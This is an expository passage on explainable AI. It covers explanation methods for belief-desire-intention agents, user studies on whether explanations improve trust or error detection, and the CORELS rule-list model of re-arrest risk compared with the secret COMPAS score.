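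The method worked on all three small programs used to evaluate it, but some answers were more useful than others. In one program, a self-driving car turns left at an intersection where it usually turns right. Ex-Plan reports that the car had removed the belief that its chosen route went right, which the plan for turning right required. A passenger would want to know that heavy traffic caused the change of route. The log contains the traffic report, but Ex-Plan can trace the cause further back only if the log also links each event to the plan that produced it.

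Ex-Plan cannot explain why the agent did not choose an alternative that was possible. For example, the coffee agent could have borrowed a colleague's card, so its log contains no event that ruled this out. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the log would also have to record why the agent selected one applicable plan over another.

### Dialogue and different levels of detail

To use Ex-Plan, a person has to name a foil that matches an action in the program, but they can start a dialogue with less information. Winikoff and colleagues describe an earlier method in which two parties with different views of a run gradually reveal their traces to each other. One asks why the agent acted, and the other names the plan. The first can then ask about the beliefs behind the plan, and then about the sensor readings or earlier plans behind those beliefs.

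Suppose a rover stops at a waypoint instead of going on to collect a sample. The rover and its operator agree that it had reached the waypoint and still had the goal of collecting the sample. They then find that the operator thought the terrain was safe, but the rover had stopped believing this. The dialogue ends with the sensor reading behind the rover's change of belief, because the program contains no further reason. It can also end when the operator learns of a plan they didn't know about, or learns that two plans have a different order of priority than they thought.

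This method resembles MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, but it is meant to find the point where the person's picture of the run differs from the agent's. Its main drawback is the effort it takes, since, as Davies and Esfandiari point out, a person may have to ask a long series of questions before reaching the decisive fact.

Yan and colleagues instead vary the vocabulary of the explanation by audience. Their robot refuses its owner's request for beer because the owner has passed the daily limit. A programmer receives a detailed account that includes the owner's message, the plans the robot considered and the commands it executed. A designer learns that the robot could not achieve the goal and handled the failure with a plan called "too_much_beer". The owner would learn that the robot could not satisfy the request because of the daily limit.

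All three accounts should come from the same log, and Yan and colleagues require them to be consistent. If one event explains another in the designer's account, the corresponding events in the programmer's account must be linked in the same way. Their prototype produces the accounts for programmers and designers but not the one for owners, which needs extra knowledge about the system's purpose.

People have to supply that knowledge, and they can get it wrong. In its prepared message, the robot tells the owner that the Department of Health does not allow more than ten beers a day. But under the printed program, the robot refuses a request only if the owner has already had more than ten, so it would deliver an eleventh beer before refusing. Someone who reads the program can find this mistake, but the owner sees only the message.

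### Reasons that the log does not contain

The beer limit also shows how a log can omit a reason. The robot works out whether it has delivered "too much beer" when needed, by counting that day's deliveries and comparing the total with the limit, and does not store the result as a belief. The log may therefore contain every delivery but no event at which the limit took effect.

Davies and Esfandiari call this a weakness of Ex-Plan, which searches for an event that changed the condition. They suggest logging the result of each rule when the program evaluates it. AgentSpeaX expands a rule only when all the rule's premises are stored beliefs. It could therefore report that the condition "too much beer" held, but not the count, which an owner who suspected a counting error would need.

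### Preferences inferred from a choice

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Jo prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. In the 2026 paper's example, the agent has money but goes to the kitchen, and the answer is that it prefers kitchen coffee. The preferences differ because Jo's is specified in advance, while the other agent's is inferred from what it did.

The inference is reasonable if the agent selects the option it values most. But if a programmer meant the agent to favour the shop and listed the plans in the wrong order, the agent would go to the kitchen because of that mistake, which the answer would present as a preference. No record of that run could contradict the answer, because the procedure derived the preference from the same choice that the preference is supposed to explain.

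A preference stored in advance is easier to check, because an investigator can compare it with the choice and notice a conflict. Storing preferences can also make explanations fuller. If quality matters most to Jo but other concerns can outweigh it, the 2021 program can explain that Jo chose the worse kitchen coffee because it was cheaper and closer. Winikoff notes that programmers can add this information to the trees in the newer method too.

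AgentSpeaX gives more cautious explanations of programs in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. Jason normally goes through plans in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first applicable one. The explainer reports which earlier plans failed, and mentions a preference only if the program contains separate information about one. As with the order of MYCIN's rules, there may or may not be a good reason for the order of the plans.

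### Learned models inside the agent

Machine learning can replace any part of a BDI agent, and Agiollo and Omicini organise their survey by which part it replaces. The effect on the agent's explanations depends on which part is replaced.

If a neural network turns camera images into beliefs, the agent can still explain how those beliefs led to its choice of plan. The trace does not show why the network produced a false belief, such as the rover's belief that a shadow was an obstacle, so explaining that error requires a separate method.

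If a learned model selects among plans that people wrote, the trace still shows which plans were applicable and which one the model picked, but not why, because the model is opaque. The explanation "the agent preferred plan B" would only restate that the model selected plan B.

The gap is larger when a language model writes the plans. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) describes such models as "black boxes" whose internal decision processes are very hard to discern. Winikoff and colleagues warn that generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure, which may make behaviour harder to trace. If the model writes only one plan for a situation, the agent also has no stored alternatives to compare it with, so it cannot explain why it chose that plan instead of another.

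When a language model generates the plan, the agent can still explain part of its behavior if it saves the plan, including its conditions, and a conventional BDI program carries it out exactly. The trace would show why each step followed from the plan, but not why the model wrote that plan. If the language model also carries out the steps, it is uncertain whether its actions follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) observes that tests of such agents usually report whether they completed the task, not the planning that led to the result.

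NatBDI, a system described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), avoids part of this problem. Developers write its plans in a restricted form of English, so the agent can work with language while its options still come from people.

### What an investigator can learn from the trace

Suppose the self-driving car turns left because of a traffic report and hits a cyclist. A single explanation, prepared for the passenger at the time, might mention only the traffic. With the full trace, an investigator can ask questions nobody anticipated, each with a different foil.

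Investigators can find out when the car received the traffic report, when it dropped the route to the right and which plan it then selected. They can also check the report against the traffic service's records. If the service never sent it, they would next examine the car's communication software. If the report was real, they can look at the conditions of the left-turn plan and ask why it did not require the car to check for cyclists.

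The investigators may also ask why the car did not stop. Neither Winikoff's method nor Ex-Plan can explain this if the programmers never wrote a plan for stopping there, because both compare only the options in the program. But the investigators could see from the plan library that the plan was missing, and then ask the car's designers why.

For this to work, the company must keep the plans as they stood on the day of the accident, since a later update could make the same trace look reasonable or absurd. Ex-Plan logs each plan when the agent loads it, but is designed on the assumption that the plans do not change afterwards. Investigators also need to know what the software does not record, or they may take a gap in the log as evidence that nothing happened. If the company holds the only copy of the log, they have to trust that nobody has altered it. The car's explainer cannot help them detect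 changes, because it would generate explanations from an edited trace in the same way.

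## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Winikoff's test on random goal-plan trees measured how long explanations were, but not whether they help people. To find that out, researchers have asked people which explanations they prefer and how much they trust the system. They have also tested whether people can predict what a system will do, notice its mistakes or work out who was at fault in an accident. The last two tests matter most for accountability, but only a few experiments have included them.

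### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff recruited people online to read about two BDI agents, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that assists a search-and-rescue team. For each agent, the survey described three situations and what the agent did in them. One group also read full explanations, another read contrastive explanations, and a third received no explanation. Software selected the reasons from a goal-plan tree, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

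In one situation, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation gives three reasons: the robot wanted to make pancake mix, it wanted to make pancakes, and it did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation gives only the third reason.

After each situation, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should (yes, no or unsure). Those who had read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding of the system. Participants completed a longer trust questionnaire after the third situation for each system. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations and chose the one they preferred.

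Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, about 35 in each group. Of the people left out, 30 failed at least one attention check and 27 gave inconsistent answers to the short and long questions about trust.

Participants who received contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone significantly more than those who received full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. For full explanations, one passage in the paper gives medians of 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another reverses them, but both are lower than the contrastive medians either way. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that explaining an action increased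 trust.

The results for preference and for confidence that the system had acted correctly varied by situation:

| What the system did | Explanation people preferred | Confidence that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
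| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone gave supplies to a rescuer | No significant preference | No significant difference |
| Drone flew to the depot for supplies | No significant preference | No significant difference |

In the spatula and charging situations, people preferred the full explanation when they compared the two. Yet participants who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than participants who had read none. Winikoff suggests that a long or complex explanation may reduce confidence, and mentions a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

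Participants may have preferred full explanations in these two situations more because of the foil than because of length. The contrastive explanation for the spatula explained why the robot did not flip the pancake by throwing it, so it left out that the first side was ready. As Winikoff notes, participants may not have considered throwing a likely option.

The charging situation is an even clearer example. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew to a charging station instead, and a reader would probably want to know why. The contrastive explanation compared flying to the station with charging the battery. The only reason it gave was that the drone was not at the station yet, and it did not mention the low battery.

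Some of the evidence is weaker than the summary of results suggests. In the two situations about supplies, the full explanation mentions a task to guide the rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions omit this confusing reason, which may account for some of the difference in trust in the drone but cannot account for the difference in trust in the robot. Contrastive explanations improved people's rating of their own understanding in only one of the six situations. With six independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five.

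### Which reasons people prefer

Earlier studies asked people to rank explanations that gave different kinds of reasons. Winikoff and colleagues gave 109 people five explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour. The two most popular types both included valuings. One combined a valuing with the agent's beliefs, and the other compared the options, for example by saying that the chosen coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Explanations that contained only beliefs, or a goal and beliefs, were less popular.

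Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used the example of a phone assistant that buys its owner a bus ticket home, surprising the owner, who usually walks or cycles. The assistant's possible reasons include beliefs (no bicycle was available), a desire (to let the owner catch the bus) and a valuing (the bus was fastest, and speed mattered most to the owner). Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about 11, compared with about 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire.

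People were less likely to prefer an explanation that also mentioned preparation, in this case that the owner needed a ticket to take the bus. But only one of the five explanations included this, and it was also the longest. People's favourite explanation was longer than two of the others, so they did not simply want the shortest one.

The pancake and drone experiment compared longer and shorter lists of goals and beliefs, and none of its explanations contained a valuing. It may therefore underestimate how well people would respond to explanations that included preferences. However, people may find a valuing appealing even when the 2026 method has only inferred it from the agent's choice, which makes it hard to check.

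*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* examined when a robot should explain itself by asking 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. For example, when asked to move cups from the table to the dishwasher, the robot went to the dishwasher first because it could not open the door while holding anything. The odds that a participant wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high for each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale.

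Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the average to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only the action or only the overall goal scored below 1.6.

The paper therefore proposes that the robot keep a list of which actions the user expects to follow one another, and explain any action that breaks the pattern. This could spare people many pointless explanations. But a wrong action can fit the pattern, and the robot would not explain it.

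### Trust when the system is right and when it is wrong

In Winikoff's six situations, the robot and the drone acted sensibly, so Winikoff treats greater trust as a good result. None of the situations involved a mistake, such as the robot using salt instead of sugar or the drone abandoning a rescuer for no reason. If contrastive explanations also increased trust in such cases, they would make the mistakes harder to catch.

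A helpful explanation should make people more willing to accept an AI's correct actions and less willing to accept its incorrect ones, so an experiment has to include both to test whether explanations help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues that looked at both, with over 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even when those decisions were wrong.

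The same reasoning applies to Winikoff's finding that people were less confident after full explanations. That was a bad result because the robot and the drone had acted correctly. If they had made a mistake, the same doubt could have led someone to stop them.

### Readable and opaque price models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) directly tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that adds a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two or eight features.

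With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Participants therefore received almost identical advice and differed only in which parts of the model they could see.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the readable two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow their model more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction.

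The experiment ended with two unusual apartments. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people, using prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

Being able to predict a model's output therefore did not help people recognise when the output was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. And people who had just worked out the model's high price may have kept their own estimates close to it.

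The last two experiments support this account. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and they could see these estimates when they made their final ones. The readable model no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the readable model again corrected the price less than people with the opaque model. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

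The warning removed the readable model's disadvantage but did not give it an advantage. These results come from members of the public using one simple kind of model, so they may not apply to experts or to other decisions.

The participants also judged one apartment after another, which is a different task from looking for faults in the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading the model. They saw that it placed a very high value on each extra bathroom, so they knew what kind of apartment it would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. An auditor could use a readable model in the same way.

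### Later tests with bicycle rentals

Two more recent studies used additive models, which calculate each factor's contribution separately and then add the contributions up. Users can see each contribution as a curve or a set of bars. The models predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from factors such as temperature, wind and time of day.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, showed the model's curves to about half of their 280 participants. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60% of those who did not. Participants who saw the curves were wrong by an average of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for the others. Neither difference was significant. Letting people adjust the predictions had a much larger effect. When they could adjust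 them by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose the model, compared with 51% when they could not change them.

A small benefit is still possible, because Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed almost 1,300 participants to detect an effect of the size they observed. Participants also saw the curves before making predictions and may not have studied them. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, so the experiment mainly tested whether people would use good advice.

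Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, instead gave 42 people a faulty model, trained on too little data, that made implausible predictions, such as more bicycle rentals in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases, with the curves on screen and feedback after each answer, and then made predictions without feedback. Their average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model.

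The participants were less successful at identifying where the model was wrong. They found the faulty range of a factor in about 33% of questions, compared with 17% for random guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model did not help them significantly more than a written list of questions and answers.

These results show that people can improve on a faulty readable model, but not that its readability helped them. The feedback also revealed mistakes, and most people know without seeing any curves that strong wind discourages cycling. Kruschel and colleagues did not include a group with an opaque model, but they plan to include one in a larger study.

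### Assigning fault for driving incidents

*Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, comes closest to testing accountability directly. It tested whether explanations from a self-driving car helped people work out who had broken the rules of the road. Omeiza (2022) describes the experiment in detail in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*.

The researchers showed 24 sequences of pictures, including near misses and collisions, to 101 people in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine being passengers in a self-driving car. Each of four groups read a different kind of caption. In one near miss, another vehicle pulls out of a side road and the car stops. The "what" caption says only that the car stopped to avoid a collision. The "why not" caption says that the car can't continue because a vehicle has unexpectedly moved into its path, and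 that vehicles on the side road must give way. The other two groups read "why" captions, which gave the reason for an action, or "what if" captions, which gave the outcome of a possible action.

Participants then took a quiz without captions. In ten of its 30 questions, they had to identify who had or had not broken the rules. The average score on these ten was 5.3, and the group given the contrastive "why not" captions did significantly better than each of the other groups.

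Neither participants' trust nor their opinions of the captions reliably showed how well they performed. Their trust in self-driving cars mostly fell during the study, and the change had almost no correlation with their quiz scores (0.04). The "why" group rated its captions higher than the "why not" group did (3.83 versus 3.34 out of 5), but the "why not" group was better at assigning fault.

The "why not" captions may have helped because they stated the rules clearly, rather than because they drew a contrast. Omeiza's template for near misses and collisions required "why not" captions to state the relevant rule emphatically, while "why" captions had to mention the offence. Some of the rules were new to participants because the researchers had invented some road signs and made traffic keep to the right, so people who read the clearest statements of the rules would have had an advantage in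 the quiz. Evidence that stating the rules helps would still be useful, because passengers or investigators can't assign fault from a description of events alone.

The researchers also wrote the captions by hand, so the experiment does not show that a car's software could produce equally helpful ones. In the collisions that participants studied, another road user had broken the rules, and the template for "why not" captions required a statement of why the self-driving car was in the right. A manufacturer would have an interest in giving passengers explanations like these. Omeiza did not test whether passengers who had read them would recognise a collision that was the self-driving car's fault.

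## A rule list that predicts re-arrest

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a defendant whose release depends on a predicted risk has a strong reason to study the model closely, and so does the defendant's lawyer. Many courts and parole boards in the United States use COMPAS, a risk score that a private company sells without publishing the formula.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues asked whether a model short enough to memorise could predict as well. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produces a list of if-then rules. The user reads them from the top and stops at the first one that applies.

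They used records from Broward County, Florida, of people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had compiled the records. The task was to predict whether each person would be charged with a new crime within two years. CORELS found this list:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
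3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The list has a built-in explanation for each prediction, as three invented defendants show. Daniel is 19 and has no prior offences, but the list predicts a new charge because he is a man aged 18 to 20. Maria is 24 and has two prior offences. She is a year too old for the rule about people in their early twenties, so the list predicts no new charge. Paul is 40 and has five prior offences, and the list predicts a new charge because he has more than three.

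To test lists like this one, Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 records into ten parts. For each part, they learned a list from the other nine and tested it on that part. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right for 66.0% when a score of 5 or more was counted as predicting a new charge. Results varied by almost two percentage points between parts, so the two were equally accurate for practical purposes. Neither was very accurate. About 46% of the people were charged again, so predicting no new charge for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

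### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS gives every possible list a score, and lower scores are better:

score = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

A penalty for each added rule, λ (lambda), keeps the list short. The final "otherwise, predict no" carries no penalty. In the Broward County tests, λ was 0.005, so a rule was worth adding only if it prevented errors for at least 0.5% of the people in the training data, or about 31 of 6,217.

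The rules came from a pool of about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Even with a limit of five rules, these conditions can form about 25 billion lists. Older algorithms avoid searching them all by choosing the rule that looks best at each step and never reconsidering it, so nobody can tell how far the resulting list is from the best one.

CORELS uses branch and bound. It builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time, and stores the best complete list so far. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest score that any continuation could reach. If that is not lower than the best list's score, it discards the unfinished list and every list that begins the same way.

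Suppose there are 1,000 people and λ is 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 300 people, so its score is 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. CORELS now examines an unfinished list with two rules, which apply to 700 people and misclassify 320 of them. Rules added below these can affect only the other 300 people. Even if they classified all 300 correctly, the score would be at least 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules without computing its score.

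A small refinement lets CORELS discard more lists. If the two rules had misclassified 305 people, the lowest possible score would be 0.325, which is still below 0.33. But any longer list needs at least one more rule, which raises the minimum to 0.335, so CORELS only has to check the two-rule list itself.

Another bound uses people whose recorded details are identical but whose outcomes differ. Any model must get some of them wrong, and CORELS counts these unavoidable errors in advance. This bound saved the most time on the Broward County data. With all its bounds in use, CORELS examined about 28 million unfinished lists and completed the search in roughly 36 seconds on a laptop.

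When the search has nothing left to examine, it has produced a certificate of optimality, a proof that no list built from the same conditions has a lower score on the training data at the chosen λ. If the list predicts badly, this is not because the search missed a list with a better score, so critics can question the data, the conditions or the decision to use a rule list at all.

The certificate does not cover new defendants, other kinds of model or conditions left out of the pool. It also doesn't show that courts should act on the predictions. Angelino and colleagues warn against using the lists to make policy, partly because the score gives equal weight to detaining someone who would not have offended and releasing someone who goes on to offend.

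### Rudin's argument and a disputed parole score

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She warns that a model built to imitate a black box may rely on different inputs from the original, and she also points to practical problems with complicated or secret scores.

A judge has to combine the risk score with other information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) mentions a man charged with kidnapping who received the lowest risk score because he had no earlier crimes. The CORELS list also ignores the current charge, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

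Mistakes in the inputs are another problem. COMPAS draws on 137 items from a questionnaire, including how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than minimum wage. Rudin calculates that if clerks got 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the questionnaires would contain a mistake.

The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. The parole board refused to release him in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rodríguez found that one of the inputs was wrong, but the company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had affected his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. He went back to the board in 2017 with the same score and had to argue for parole in spite of it, this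 time successfully.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the correct input would have led to an earlier release, because that also depends on the weights. Rudin and colleagues conclude that letting people check their data is not enough if they can't check the calculation. If Paul could prove that he had three prior offences instead of five, anyone could use the CORELS list to see, without the company's help, that the prediction should change from yes to no.

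People can still make mistakes when they use a simple model. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. A readable model makes such an error easier to find, but someone still has to check in time.

Secrecy also made it harder for the public to judge COMPAS. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, partly because a formula its journalists fitted to the scores gave weight to race. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to that report, concluded that the journalists had failed to show bias. Rudin and colleagues found that ProPublica's formula probably misrepresented the role of age, and that models without race could reproduce the scores almost as well. Their reconstruction is also uncertain, because they had no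 data on employment, education or drug use. If the COMPAS formula had been published, all sides could have debated its effects without having to guess what it contained.

New York's parole board kept using a version of COMPAS after the Rodríguez case. Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) reports that the law professor Martha Rayner criticized this continued use and the lack of transparency around it.

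### Accuracy, cost and trade secrets

On the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. This result doesn't support the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate.

Rudin says that readable models often match black boxes when the data form a table with meaningful columns. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to faults in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for black boxes with explanations, but readable models performed just as well.

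Several of these examples come from Rudin's own work, and all of them use tabular data. They are good evidence about criminal records and loan applications, but much weaker evidence about photographs or text.

Accuracy may also be too narrow a test. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, says in its field guide that the tool assesses needs as well as risks and is meant to support professional judgement. A probation officer cannot learn from a three-rule list that someone needs treatment for addiction. But an agency could assess needs separately, and doing so would not require a secret risk formula.

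Readable models can also cost more to build. Finding the best one is computationally hard, and experts have to decide which inputs are meaningful and what form of model people in their field can use. Rudin replies that for high-stakes decisions, this work costs less than a flawed model. That may be true for society, but those who save money by skipping the work often don't suffer from the flaws. As Rudin points out, a prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong score, while the company that sold it loses nothing.

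The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. COMPAS took years of research, and a company may not invest in such work if competitors can copy the result. Rudin and colleagues accept this as a reasonable argument for protecting intellectual property, but reply that criminal justice doesn't need the incentive because academics already produce equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model.

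The New York Times article proposes a compromise in which a court shows the formula to the defence under an order not to pass it on, since trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing ideas. This might have been enough for Rodríguez, but it would not help researchers or voters who want to examine the score.

Some defenders of secrecy also worry that people will game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed measure should reward real improvement, as when a borrower raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. The CORELS list is hard to game because defendants cannot change their age or past offences.

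Rudin considers a legal right to an explanation too weak by itself, because the explanation may be inaccurate, and discusses two stronger rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The second, milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin admits that the ban could discourage companies from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. The milder rule avoids much of that risk and would still let the public see how much accuracy a black box adds.

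### Many models that fit almost equally well

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. For many datasets, a large number of different models predict almost equally well. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model of a given kind whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the best score is 0.330 and the tolerance is 3%, the set contains every such model that scores 0.3399 or less.

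Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can read. This is a conjecture, although the Broward County results fit it. A large and varied set also makes it harder to defend a particular model, because accuracy alone does not explain why someone chose that one.

Angelino and colleagues provide an example. When they allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found a different list:

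1. If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, predict no.

This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. But for two of the three invented defendants, it gives the opposite answer:

| Defendant | List that uses age, sex and prior offences | List that uses age and prior offences |
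|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 19, no prior offences | Yes, because he is a man aged 18 to 20 | No, because no rule applies |
| Maria, 24, two prior offences | No, because no rule applies | Yes, because she is under 25 with two or three prior offences |
| Paul, 40, five prior offences | Yes, because he has more than three prior offences | Yes, because he has more than three prior offences |

Every reason in the table is faithful, so a court using the list that includes sex could truthfully tell Daniel which rule applied to him. But if Daniel replied that an equally good list would have predicted no re-arrest for him, the court could not answer by citing the rule. It could not answer by citing a certificate either, because each list is certified as the best one for the inputs the researchers allowed. The court would have to explain why it considers a defendant's sex at all.

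Leaving out a different tenth of the records could also change the prediction for Maria. In seven of the ten tests, CORELS produced a list with no rule for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. In the other three, it added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

### Listing the alternatives

Until recently, few people could find out how many such alternatives existed. This is harder for decision trees, in which each answer leads to a different question. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 billion billion possible trees.

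Newer algorithms make the search much faster. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches thoroughly for the first few questions and chooses the later ones quickly, because a poor choice there does less harm. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents one that lists the trees from best score to worst, so a user can stop once they have enough.

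*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, PRAXIS, that accepts a small risk of missing some trees. For each possible question, PRAXIS quickly completes a good tree and checks its score. It drops the question if the score is outside the tolerance and explores further otherwise. On one set of COMPAS records, it took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 and 65 seconds for two exact methods, and found every tree within the tolerance. On other datasets where the full set of trees was known, it found more than 98% of them on average.

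These methods require yes-or-no features, so someone first has to divide ages into bands. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, introduce the first method that lists the whole set exactly while using the order of values such as age. They found that an analysis with only a few coarse cut-points can miss many good trees, some important features and some of the people who receive conflicting predictions. The choice of cut-points also affects individuals, since the prediction for Maria depends on whether a band ends at 23 or 25. An exact search can still take days, but a faster version finds nearly all the trees.

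*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) lets planners test a decision against the whole set of near-optimal trees without listing them. Its method searches the set for trees under which the decision would miss its targets.

A court could use such tools to identify defendants whose prediction depends on which of many good models it adopted, and send those cases to a judge with no score attached. It could also search those models for one that doesn't use sex, or one with more equal error rates. But an agency could use the same freedom to pick whichever model gives the results it wants. To hold the agency to account, outsiders would need to see the alternatives and its reasons for choosing, preferably written down before anyone knew which defendants would benefit.

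### Arrests, crimes and fairness

These models predict new charges rather than new crimes, because the Broward County records show only whether someone was charged again. Innocent people are sometimes charged, and many offenders are never caught. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will collect more prior offences and more new charges for the same behaviour. A model that gives them higher risks will then look accurate, because the same policing produced both the inputs and the outcomes.

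The word "yes" in the list also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. For each rule, CORELS predicts the more common outcome among the people the rule applies to. A rule can therefore predict a new charge when only slightly more than half of those people were charged again, and a judge who sees only the "yes" may think a new charge is almost certain.

Among people who were not charged again, the CORELS lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS lists do not use race, but Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. This explains how the difference in errors arises, but does not settle whether it is acceptable.

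Statistical scores can still be better than the alternatives. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), risk assessments have helped some jurisdictions reduce costs, racial disparity and the number of people in prison. Rudin and colleagues argue that people can debate fairness more easily if they can see the model, whichever definition of fairness they prefer.

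A rule that people can see can still be unfair. Daniel has no recorded offences, and his prediction is based entirely on his age and sex. Rudin describes a 1928 model with a rule anybody could read, which raised a person's predicted risk of violating parole if they were a "recent immigrant".

In 2025, ProPublica reported on a Louisiana law that transferred much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER. The score uses factors that prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner could understand exactly how the score works and still have no way to earn an earlier release.

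## An additive model of pneumonia risk compared with post-hoc attribution

A rule list works well when a few yes-or-no conditions carry most of the information. Hospital records contain dozens of measurements, and a patient's risk may rise a little with each degree of fever or year of age. An additive model, like those that predicted apartment prices and bicycle rentals in the earlier experiments, handles such data by giving each measurement its own graph and adding up the values from the graphs.

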